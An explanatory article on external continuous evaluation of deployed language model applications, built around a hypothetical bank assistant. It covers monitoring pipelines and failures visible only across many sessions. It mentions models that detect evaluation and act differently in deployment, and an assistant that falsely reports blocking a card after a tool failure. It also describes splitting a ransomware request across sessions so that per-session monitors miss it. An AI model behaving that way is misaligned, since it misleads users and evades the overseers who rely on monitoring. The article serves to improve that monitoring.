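# External continuous evaluation of language model applications, and the failures that show only across many sessions

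## What external continuous evaluation is

External continuous evaluation is the repeated checking of a language model application after its release, by a system that runs separately from it. The application is the whole product, such as a customer service assistant or a coding agent, and includes the language model and the instructions, tools, documents and filters around it. The separate system, called an external evaluation service, has its own code, credentials and records. It sends the application test questions on a schedule, scores samples of its real conversations, and compares large numbers of those conversations with one another. The service is "external" because it is separate from the application, and either a team inside the company or an outside firm can run it.

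Website operators check their products in much the same way. Language models are harder to check because the same question can get different answers and a wrong answer often looks exactly like a right one.

### The parts of an application

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an application of this kind as a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software assembles an input and passes it to the model, which produces text. The software then turns that text into an action, which may be a reply to the user or a call to a tool such as a database search, and adds the result to the input for the next round. The application also has written instructions, a memory or a search over documents, the tools, and guardrails, which are checks that can block or change what the application does.

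A hypothetical bank runs an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The model comes from a provider, a company that trains or serves models. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that runs an application built on a model. Bank staff wrote the assistant's instructions, which forbid investment advice and require it to pass large disputes to a person. A search step fetches passages from the fee schedule and the product terms. The assistant can use tools to look up a balance, block a card or open a dispute, and a filter checks each reply before the customer sees it.

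At three minutes each, reading a month's million conversations would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 300 employees. The bank will therefore read only a small fraction of them, and how it chooses which ones to read matters a good deal.

Some vocabulary is easiest to learn from this assistant:

- A **session** is one continuous conversation or agent run, from its first input to its end. A customer asks why a shop declined her card, the assistant looks up the account and explains that the card has expired, and she closes the chat.
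- A **trace** is the stored record of a session. Hers holds the messages, the account lookup and its result, the times, and the version numbers of the model and the instructions.
- A **probe** is a test input that the service sends to the application itself, usually on a schedule. Every hour a test account asks what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and the service compares the answer with the fee schedule.
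- A **judge model** is a language model that scores sessions against a written criterion. The bank could give one a trace and ask whether the assistant quoted a fee that does not appear in the fee schedule.
- A **per-session monitor** is a check that scores each session alone, without looking at any other. A rule that flags every session containing a full card number is one. A judge model that reads traces one at a time is another.

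### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called the decoder picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice early on can alter everything after it. In an application with tools, the actions can differ as well as the wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent that receives the same customer message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account first, and in another it recommends escalation to a person.

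A setting called temperature controls how randomly the decoder picks each token. Even at zero, where it always takes the most probable token, answers to the same input still vary in practice. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces the cause to arithmetic. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size and shape of the batch affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digit of a result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can determine which one the decoder picks. The bank's assistant can therefore give a customer a different answer depending on which other requests arrive at the same time.

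*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at temperature zero produced different outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and under a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b, a small open model from Meta. Both models are old by now, so the figures show that this variation exists and differs between models, but they are a poor guide to its present size.

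The input also often looks the same when it isn't. The customer types the same words, but the search step returns a newer document or the account lookup returns a different balance, so the model receives different text. Fixing the random draw doesn't prevent this because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can't stop a database row or a web page from changing.

All of that can happen within an hour. Over months, the application itself also changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust prompts, and document collections grow and shift. A behaviour change is a difference over time in how the application answers the same kind of input, whatever the cause. *GardenBench* (2026), a small test that its developers run daily on released models, may have recorded one. In a trial run in July 2026,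 the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests a link, but the dip was small and scores on this test vary from day to day anyway. An evaluator at the bank has the same difficulty with a single answer that differs from yesterday's, which could reflect a behaviour change or just random variation in the model's output.

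### Three places to check

Most checking today happens before release. Developers run the application on sets of test questions, staff try to provoke bad replies, and the company can hold the product back if the results are poor. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that these controlled tests cannot account for the variety of real use. They note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently in deployment. Test results also go out of date. If the bank tests its assistant in March and replaces the fee schedule in May, the March results no longer describe the application in use.

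Checking can also happen inside the application, while it answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the typical tool for moderating content as a safeguard classifier, a model that predicts whether a user's prompt or the application's output is harmful. A guardrail can act on that prediction by blocking the reply or masking part of it. Once the product is live, only a check at this stage can keep a bad reply from a customer. But it has to run quickly and use little compute because the customer is waiting, and it usually has only the current conversation to go on. The bank's filter will catch a card number, but a polite, fluent sentence that quotes last year's fee contains nothing that would obviously trigger it. A filter also tends to share software and settings with the assistant it guards, so one faulty update can disable both.

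An external evaluation service can test the live application without delaying customers. It can spend minutes on a single session, check each quoted fee against the schedule, or ask the assistant the same question fifty times and count how often it gives each answer. It can repeat the same probes from week to week. Most importantly, it can compare thousands of sessions. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with an imagined hospital that uses a language model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally omits information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the three, staff can see that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and they can fix the problem.

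An external service usually cannot stop a reply, and by the time it flags the wrong fee, the customer has read the reply and perhaps acted on it. The service can alert people, who then correct the instructions, withdraw a tool or write to the customers affected. It also depends on what the deployer provides. With probes alone, it can examine only how the assistant treats test customers, and it needs traces to examine how the assistant treats real ones. The bank therefore has good reason to keep its filter and its pre-release tests even if it buys the best external service.

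### From server checks to language models

The two basic techniques, sending probes and scoring traces, come from software operations. In synthetic monitoring, a script acts as a customer and follows a set path through a website at fixed intervals, so that operators can learn of a fault before a real customer runs into it. A probe also acts as a customer, but it asks the application a question. Trace scoring developed from real user monitoring, in which software records what actual visitors do and how long they wait. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large services, distinguishes white-box monitoring, which relies on metrics and logs from a system's internals, from black-box monitoring, which means "testing externally visible behavior as a user would see it". A service that only sends probes is a black-box monitor, but one that also receives traces has some of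 the white-box view.

Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, which builds automated tests and monitoring into the whole life of a program. MLOps later did the same for machine learning, but it also had to deal with faults that server checks miss. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes these as "silent failures", in which a system stays up and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. The usual remedy was to compare incoming data with a reference set, often the model's training data, and to raise an alarm when the two diverged.

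Kellogg and colleagues argue that this remedy fits language models badly. A model that predicts sepsis learned one task from a bounded group of patients, so its performance should be expected to fall as patients change. A general language model was never trained for the hospital's task. Its training data are vast and often unknown, so a gap between them and today's patients is not a clear warning of a problem. The argument challenges one assumption about why performance declines, but monitoring is still needed, because Kellogg and colleagues expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that nobody can predict. The bank could still usefully learn that its customers had started asking about a new subject, but a person or a program would have to read the answers to tell whether they had got worse.

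In the sources that Naveed and colleagues collected, monitoring of older machine learning systems relies largely on statistical comparisons and fixed rules, while monitoring of generative systems relies on judge models and inspecting traces. Judge models make it possible to read at scale, but they are themselves language models, and Kellogg and colleagues insist that each one needs validation and continuing oversight for every quality it scores.

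### The state of practice

The broadest account of how organisations monitor these systems is the NIST publication, numbered AI 800-4 and issued in March 2026. Its authors work, or worked, mostly at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 invited specialists from outside government, and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in all. The authors also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring:

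| Category | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

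A wrong fee at the bank is a functional problem, and perhaps a compliance problem too. A slow server is an operational problem, and ordinary software tools already exist for those.

Rao and colleagues mainly found that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring after release, but that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still immature. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and did not know which outside tools were any good. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial ones. Participants also found it hard to set a baseline, to decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review, and to get reliable correct answers for scoring a live system.

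Participants could not agree on who is responsible for monitoring or for fixing the problems it uncovers. One said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events", and another asked how to build lasting infrastructure for continuous evaluation from outside the organisation. Participants were also unsure how often to evaluate ("Does continuous really mean continuous?"), and some asked whether evaluations should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events such as a new model version. They also asked which measurements from pre-release testing still apply after release and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

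These are opinions from the hosts' notes, which two reviewers sorted into themes, so they show what worries practitioners but not how common each problem is. They are also more than a year old. Newer work gives little sign that the evidence has improved. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) judges that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and response times. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. An untested tool may still work well, but a bank that wants to buy one has little evidence beyond the vendor's claims.

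Another gap in the NIST account concerns what a record of individual incidents can capture. Rao and colleagues take up a question from earlier research on incident reporting about how a reporting system should record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

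## Why some failures show only across many sessions

Someone who reads sessions one at a time can miss a failure for five reasons, and better reading fixes only some of them. We can tell which by considering a perfect reader at the bank, who knows every fee, rule and law and never misjudges what she sees. She reads one session from start to finish, then forgets it completely before opening the next. A judge model that scores sessions one at a time has the same restriction and also makes mistakes, so it cannot catch any failure that she would miss.

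| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Could the perfect reader catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A plain failure happens in very few sessions | Yes, if someone hands her the right session |
| Group differences | Acceptable answers go to different groups at different rates | No |
| Accumulation | Harm builds up over one person's many sessions | Only if the person describes it |
| Split evidence | Harmless-looking requests together serve one harmful end | No |
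| Uniformity | Everyone gets the same reasonable answer | No |

An aggregate-only failure is a property of a set of sessions that nobody can establish from a single session. Every mechanism in the table except rarity can produce one. A rare failure is fully visible in the session where it happens, but that session is hard to find among a million others.

### Properties of a trace and properties of a set

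Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out this distinction for computer security. They model a system as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it when every one of its traces is permitted:

T ⊆ P

"The assistant never displays a full card number" is a rule of this kind. A single trace in which the assistant displays one is enough to prove a violation.

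A hyperproperty is a set H whose members are themselves sets of traces. Each member is a whole system that the policy permits, and T satisfies the policy when it is one of those members:

T ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that the mean response time over all of a system's executions must stay below one second. A single trace with a three-second wait is not enough to tell whether the system breaks this rule, because the mean also depends on the delays in all the other traces. Another example is noninterference, a confidentiality policy that forbids the commands of users with high security clearance from affecting what users with low clearance observe. To check it, an analyst has to compare a trace with a second one that lacks the high-clearance users' commands.

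The same reasoning shows why the perfect reader fails. Suppose one bank's assistant gives cautious advice to older and younger customers equally often, while a second bank's assistant gives it to older customers more often. Any session at the second bank could also have happened, word for word, at the first. However skilled the reader is, she has to give that session the same verdict at both banks, even though only the second treats older and younger customers differently.

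In the theory, T contains every trace the system could produce, but the bank has only the sessions that took place, and often just a sample of those. It can therefore estimate whether its assistant satisfies a hyperproperty, but only with a margin of error.

### Rare failures

Suppose the bank's assistant occasionally tells a customer that it has blocked her lost card when the tool call actually failed. The trace holds both the error and the false reassurance, so any competent reader would spot the problem. If this happens in 1 in 10,000 sessions and the bank handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, an average of 100 customers a month will wrongly believe their card is blocked. A pre-release test of 500 sessions would contain an average of 0.05 cases, and about 95% of such tests would contain none.

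Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point to the same mismatch at a larger scale. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Their formula for the risk also allows some queries to be more dangerous than others. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the failure, then the chance of at least one failure in n queries is:

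1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They estimated these probabilities partly by sampling many answers to the same query, and found that a model can occasionally fail on queries it nearly always handles safely. They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. So a rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every customer runs the same tiny risk, or that the assistant fails nearly every time on one unusual question. A service that tests the assistant with ordinary questions might never ask the unusual one.

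The published rates for large chatbots are about this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that these shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. These figures count users who show signs of distress, to whom a bad reply could be a serious failure. They don't measure how often the model replies badly.

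The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do, which is the same 1 in 10,000 rate as in the bank example. It warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the reported numbers considerably. Some rare failures are harder to judge than an unblocked card. When clinicians rated the model's replies in these areas, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

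Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for rare harm in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied disempowerment, meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone went on to believe or do, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

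The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, for instance when the assistant confirms a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Even half the rate would mean 38,000 cases a day, and a random sample of 500 conversations would probably contain none of them.

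### How an average can hide a failing group

Suppose the bank does measure its assistant's overall accuracy and requires at least 95%. In 95% of sessions, customers write in English, and the assistant is right 98% of the time. In the other 5%, they write in Polish, and it is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70%, or 96.6%, so the assistant meets the requirement even though it gives wrong answers in 30% of Polish sessions. If accuracy in Polish had been 90% a month earlier, the drop to 70% would have lowered overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

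The perfect reader sees each wrong answer in Polish, but she can't see that wrong answers are concentrated in that language. The average error rate doesn't show this either. Calculating the rate separately for each group does, but only if somebody has thought of the right groups.

In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and under 1% of those on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so the subject with the lowest rate had the most influence on the average.

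An average can also move when no group has changed. Say the bank's assistant fails in 8% of disputes and 1% of other sessions. If disputes grow from 10% to 30% of sessions, the overall failure rate rises from 1.7% to 3.1%, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. Sharma and colleagues had to consider this possibility when they rated more than 500,000 older conversations on which users had left feedback. Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential rose and risky subjects became more common. But disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation. The people who leave feedback may have changed as well, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

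### Group differences

In the Polish example some of the answers are wrong, but a group difference can also exist when every answer is acceptable. Suppose customers ask the bank's assistant about taking out a loan, and it sometimes urges them to speak to an adviser before they decide. The advice is reasonable in any one session, but older customers get it in 12% of their sessions and younger ones in 10%.

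The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of sessions the bank would need from each group to detect this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty if both groups got the same treatment. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists, at 80%. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap to one percentage point roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 14,700 sessions per group. With the original two-point gap, a member of staff who reads 200 sessions from each group should expect 24 cautious answers in one and 20 in the other, and chance alone often produces a difference of four.

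With a million sessions a month, the bank can easily find 3,800 per group. Explaining the gap is harder. Older customers may ask about larger loans or describe tighter finances, which would justify the extra caution. The counts can't distinguish this explanation from different treatment of the same request.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, dealt with this problem by changing only the user's name. They generated new replies to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, as if the chatbot had stored a different first name for the user, using names that suggested different genders or races. They covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, and another language model compared the replies. One message asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The model gave both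 kinds of answer to both kinds of name, but in different proportions, and replacing "5" with "some" removed the difference.

A woman will sometimes get the education answer and a man the engineering one purely by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted how often a pair of replies fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted how often a pair fitted its reverse. For gender, the net rate averaged below 0.1% over random conversations in every model, but it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, when users asked for a story. They found no significant difference in the quality of replies between groups.

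Eloundou and colleagues also searched for less obvious differences, such as a tendency to use simpler language with one group, which they describe as "only detectable in aggregate across several thousands of chats". They used the comparing model to propose features that seemed to separate the two sets of replies, and then to label every pair of replies for each feature. They dropped any feature whose difference could be due to chance, using a statistical test corrected for the number of features tried. Human raters agreed well with the model about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86), but much less about which reply used simpler language (0.48). A method this sensitive can find real differences that nobody would notice in conversation. The researchers think subtle differences could still reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users, which is plausible, but they couldn't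 measure any effect on people's lives.

All six models are about two years old or older, so the rates are out of date, but the method would work on any application that stores a name. More recently, Williams and Scurrell (2026) reviewed documented harms from 2017 to 2026 in *The Watchtower Imperative*. They argue that developers test for a typical adult and so miss how the same behaviour affects children and old people. They reason from individual cases and do not measure how rates differ by age. Some of these cases could be recognised as failures from a single exchange, such as one in 2021 in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

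### Harm that builds up over one person's sessions

A customer asks her bank's assistant whether she can afford a pair of shoes. It checks her balance and bills and correctly says yes. Over the next six months she goes from asking once a week to asking eight times a day, and she stops opening her statements because the assistant has always been right. Each session is a success on its own. Any harm is in the trend, which a reader can't see without remembering earlier sessions.

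A perfect reader who sees each conversation separately could still detect dependence if the customer expressed it. The most severe level on the dependency scale used by Sharma and colleagues includes statements like "I can't get through my day without you", which a reader can find in one conversation. She could also detect harm that builds up inside a single long conversation. Most of the reality distortion patterns they found escalated this way, with the user proposing a belief, the assistant confirming it, and the user building on the confirmation. But she would miss a person whose dependence grows over many short, separate and unremarkable chats.

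The sources argue that some harms build up over many sessions, but they offer very little measurement. Sharma and colleagues argue that single instances of disempowerment may seem innocuous but that repeated ones compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief creates new circumstances that reflect it. Privacy rules restricted them to single transcripts, a limitation they call "consequential". In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. They regard this figure as a lower bound, partly because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. Williams and Scurrell similarly expect dependency and loss of skill to accumulate over months, but they acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented the loss of professional judgment they fear in young workers.

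OpenAI comes a little closer by counting users, and estimates that 0.15% of those active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But anyone can calculate such a share from flagged messages alone, and it doesn't show whether any one person's attachment grew. Finding out would require following the same people from week to week. Users' ratings are a poor substitute, because in the feedback that Sharma and colleagues examined, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

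### Requests that are harmful only in combination

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes a user who wants to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In one session he asks for a script that encrypts all of a user's files and saves the key. In another he asks for a web page that announces the files are encrypted and demands one bitcoin. The two requests are mixed in with hundreds of ordinary ones about maintenance notices, login pages and failed uploads. An administrator might want the encryption script for backups, and a security trainer might want the web page for a drill, but together the script and the page make up most of a ransomware attack.

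They call such a group of sessions a violating witness, a subset of the traces whose combined evidence breaks a stated rule. In the cases that matter here, no single session in the witness is enough to show the violation. They note that this is close to earlier work on testing hyperproperties. The idea of a witness also explains why split evidence and group differences behave so differently in practice, though both are aggregate-only. Two sessions that jointly amount to an attack still do after the bank adds a million innocent sessions to the traces. But a gap between two groups depends on every session in both, and more data can make it vanish. An investigator can show a colleague the two sessions and ask for her opinion, but can show a group difference only through a calculation.

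At the bank, one person might ask how to change the phone number on an account, how much he can send to a new payee, and how quickly the money arrives. Thousands of honest customers ask each of these questions every week. If the questions come from three logins that have just begun to use the same device, they look more like preparation for emptying somebody's account. This conclusion is much less certain than with a failed card block, because it depends on guessing the person's purpose. An honest customer who has just bought a new phone might ask all three questions in one morning.

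### When everyone gets the same answer

The bank wants uniform answers to most questions, because most have only one correct answer, such as the fee for a cash withdrawal. Uniformity becomes a failure when a question has many good answers. Suppose customers can donate their spare change, and some ask the assistant to suggest a charity. If it suggests the same reputable charity to 20,000 customers, the bank has directed a lot of money to one organisation without anyone deciding to, and nobody could tell from any single conversation.

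In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They had each model answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the answers to the same request were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 for the pairs of models compared. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

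Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, which raises their similarity score even if the ideas differ. When they selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains, but much less than the raw figure suggests.

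Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated one of the original tests, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used a range of less common comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the original description of these answers as two clusters, but not that most of them use the river. Because less common ideas do appear, changing the instructions can bring out more of them, and different prompts did increase variety in their tests. That would be useful to a deployer such as the bank, which can rewrite its instructions but can't retrain the model.

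The main remaining complaint was that nobody had compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages and finds that, in every language, the models' answers resemble one another more closely than human answers do. The difference held in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language after correction for the number of tests. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Because the people answered the same questions as the models, it is much harder to attribute the models' uniformity to the questions. The comparison doesn't establish that the uniformity harms anyone, which depends on what people do with the answers.

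### Whether better reading would be enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the answer is a better judge model. Most failures that companies worry about, such as a false promise or a leaked card number, are visible in a single session. Judge models keep improving, and one that read every session would also catch rare failures. Even research on large collections relies on reading single sessions. Sharma and colleagues rated their 1.5 million conversations one at a time and then counted the ratings.

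Much of this is right, and a bank with a limited budget should probably improve its single-session checks first. But counting requires the whole set of sessions, and it works only if the reader has recorded the right thing about each one. A judge model that looks for faults would never note that a loan answer was cautious, since caution isn't a fault. Someone has to suspect that caution might differ between groups, or compare the two sets of answers to find the difference, as Eloundou and colleagues did. Making the judge stricter doesn't help either. To catch the ransomware from single sessions, it would have to flag everyone who asks about encrypting files. When Stein and colleagues tried a monitor that scored each trace alone, it failed almost completely on their hardest cases.

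The sceptic's best reply is that a "session" is only a convention. If the bank gave the judge all of one customer's conversations as a single record, growing reliance would be visible in one trace, and so would an attack that one person had spread over several chats. This works only if the bank may link a customer's conversations and keep them for months, a kind of access that Sharma and colleagues lacked because of privacy rules. It would not expose an attacker who spread the attack over several accounts. To show group differences or uniformity, the record would have to include all of the month's million sessions.

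## The parts of an external evaluation service

An external service can compare a month of sessions only if it has kept the right facts about each one. It processes every session in ten steps, and later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step lost.

### One session, step by step

In one of the bank's failed card blocks, a customer writes that she left her card in a taxi. The blocking tool times out and returns an error, but the assistant tells her that the card is blocked.

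| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The live session | A trace with the messages, the failed tool call, times and version numbers |
| Removal of personal data | The trace | The same trace, with codes in place of her name and numbers |
| Sampling | All the month's traces | The traces for close scoring, and the chance each had of selection |
| Queue | The selected traces | The same traces, at a pace the judge model can handle |
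| Scoring | One trace and a written criterion | A verdict and an explanation |
| Storage | The trace and the verdict | A lasting record, with the versions of application, judge and criterion |
| Comparison | Thousands of stored records | Differences between groups, versions or periods |
| Alert | A difference above a set threshold | A message to a named person, with example sessions |
| Human review | The alert and its examples | A decision on whether the failure is real, and a fix |
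| Regression test | A confirmed failure | A permanent test for every later version |

Capture tends to fail when the application does, so the worst sessions, such as those that crash, can be missing from the data. In a worked example from OpenAI, eight of 1,000 simulated runs produced no complete record, and the analysis covers the other 992. The assistant, its search step and its tools may also run on different servers with separate logs. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

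The software that removes personal data can remove too much as well as too little. If it replaces every card number with the same word, nobody can tell whether the assistant tried to block the lost card or the customer's other one. Numbered codes such as "card 1" and "card 2" keep the distinction. Any check for leaked card numbers has to run before the software removes them.

Sampling goes wrong when some sessions can never be selected, for instance because the sampler runs only during office hours. A queue can overflow and drop traces at busy times, which may also be when tools time out, so the loss isn't random. A queue that retries can also send the same trace twice, and the service needs a session number to detect the duplicate.

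The judge model then reads the trace and decides whether the assistant claimed to have done something it hadn't. This session should fail, although a judge model can get it wrong. A simpler fault is a verdict that never arrives. If the service counts a missing verdict as a pass, an outage at the judge's provider can make the assistant's results look better than they are.

Some criteria can come from the assistant's instructions. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. On 424 traces from a customer service benchmark, it found violations that scoring the final outcome had missed. At the bank, such a tool could extract the rule that large disputes must go to a person.

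Stored verdicts are much less useful without version numbers. If the failure rate jumps after the judge's provider updates its model, the assistant may have got worse, or the new judge may be stricter. The service can check which by having the new judge rescore a fixed set of old sessions.

On Monday the bank released version 42 of the assistant's instructions. By Thursday the service had scored 100 sessions under version 42 in which a tool call failed, and 19 of them contained a false claim of success, compared with one of the last 100 such sessions under version 41. A comparison like this misleads when the groups differ in some other way. For example, if the bank gave version 42 to users of its mobile app first, the app could be the cause of the increase.

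The service sends alerts. If the threshold is too low, it sends so many that staff stop reading them, and an alert achieves nothing if nobody is responsible for responding to it. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

At the bank, an employee reads the 19 sessions, agrees with the judge and corrects the instructions. Her colleagues phone the customers whose cards still work. Reviewers should also get some unflagged sessions, because the flagged ones alone don't show what the judge missed.

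Finally, the service turns the failure into a regression test. A fake blocking tool returns a timeout, and the assistant passes if it tells the customer that the block failed. Because the assistant's answers vary, the service repeats the test perhaps fifty times for each new version. These tests can become outdated without anyone noticing. If the bank replaces the blocking tool, the old test may keep passing even though customers' sessions no longer use the tool it checks.

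### Four ways in

A service can reach the application in four ways. It can send probes through the public interface, receive copies of traffic from a gateway (a server that passes requests from the application to the model and returns the replies), or receive trace logs that the application exports. It can also replay a real conversation by feeding the earlier part to a model and examining the new reply.

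| Way in | What it can see | What it misses | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | The finished reply that a customer would get | Real customers, and the steps behind the reply | The deployer, not to treat test accounts differently |
| Gateway copies | The exact text that enters and leaves the model | Calls that bypass the gateway, and changes a filter makes afterwards | Whoever runs the gateway |
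| Trace logs | The whole session, including tool calls and errors | Anything the application doesn't record | The deployer and its logging code |
| Replay | How a model responds to a real situation, as many times as needed | How the customer would have reacted, and what live tools would have returned | Whoever recorded the conversation, and the provider, to serve the same model as in production |

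Probes would probably have missed the lost card case, because the assistant makes the false claim only when the tool fails. A gateway copy would show it, since the application passes the tool's error to the model as text. A trace log would show it too, if the log includes what the assistant wrote. The service could then use replay to measure how often it happens, by giving the model the conversation up to the error a hundred times and counting the false claims.

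Collecting data from both a gateway and exported logs lets the service check each source for gaps against the other. If the gateway passes 40,000 model calls in an hour and the logs contain 39,000, the export is losing data. The service can also send a probe and check that a matching session appears in the logs a few minutes later.

### Trace logs and OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a list of named attributes. Spans form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree from a coding assistant, with a span for the whole agent run at the top and a span for each model call and tool call beneath it. The customer's request to block her card would produce spans for a model call, a tool call with an error, and another model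 call that produced the false reassurance. A tree often covers only one request, so a session can contain several trees, connected by a conversation number.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for a model call, including the provider, the settings, the number of tokens, the model requested and the model that answered. The last two can differ, as in its examples of "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613", a dated version, for the answer. An evaluator needs the dated version because the model behind a general name can change.

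By default, the conventions leave out the instructions, messages and contents of tool calls, which may be sensitive and are often large. A default export to the bank's service would show that the blocking tool failed and that the model then wrote forty tokens, but not the false claim in those tokens. The deployer can choose to record the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere under separate access controls and putting only a reference on the span. An outside evaluator then needs permission to read both places.

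The attributes for a model call include no customer identifier and no version number for the deployer's instructions, so the bank has to add both. The recording software includes the conversation number only when it has it readily available, so an application that manages its own chat history may have to supply it.

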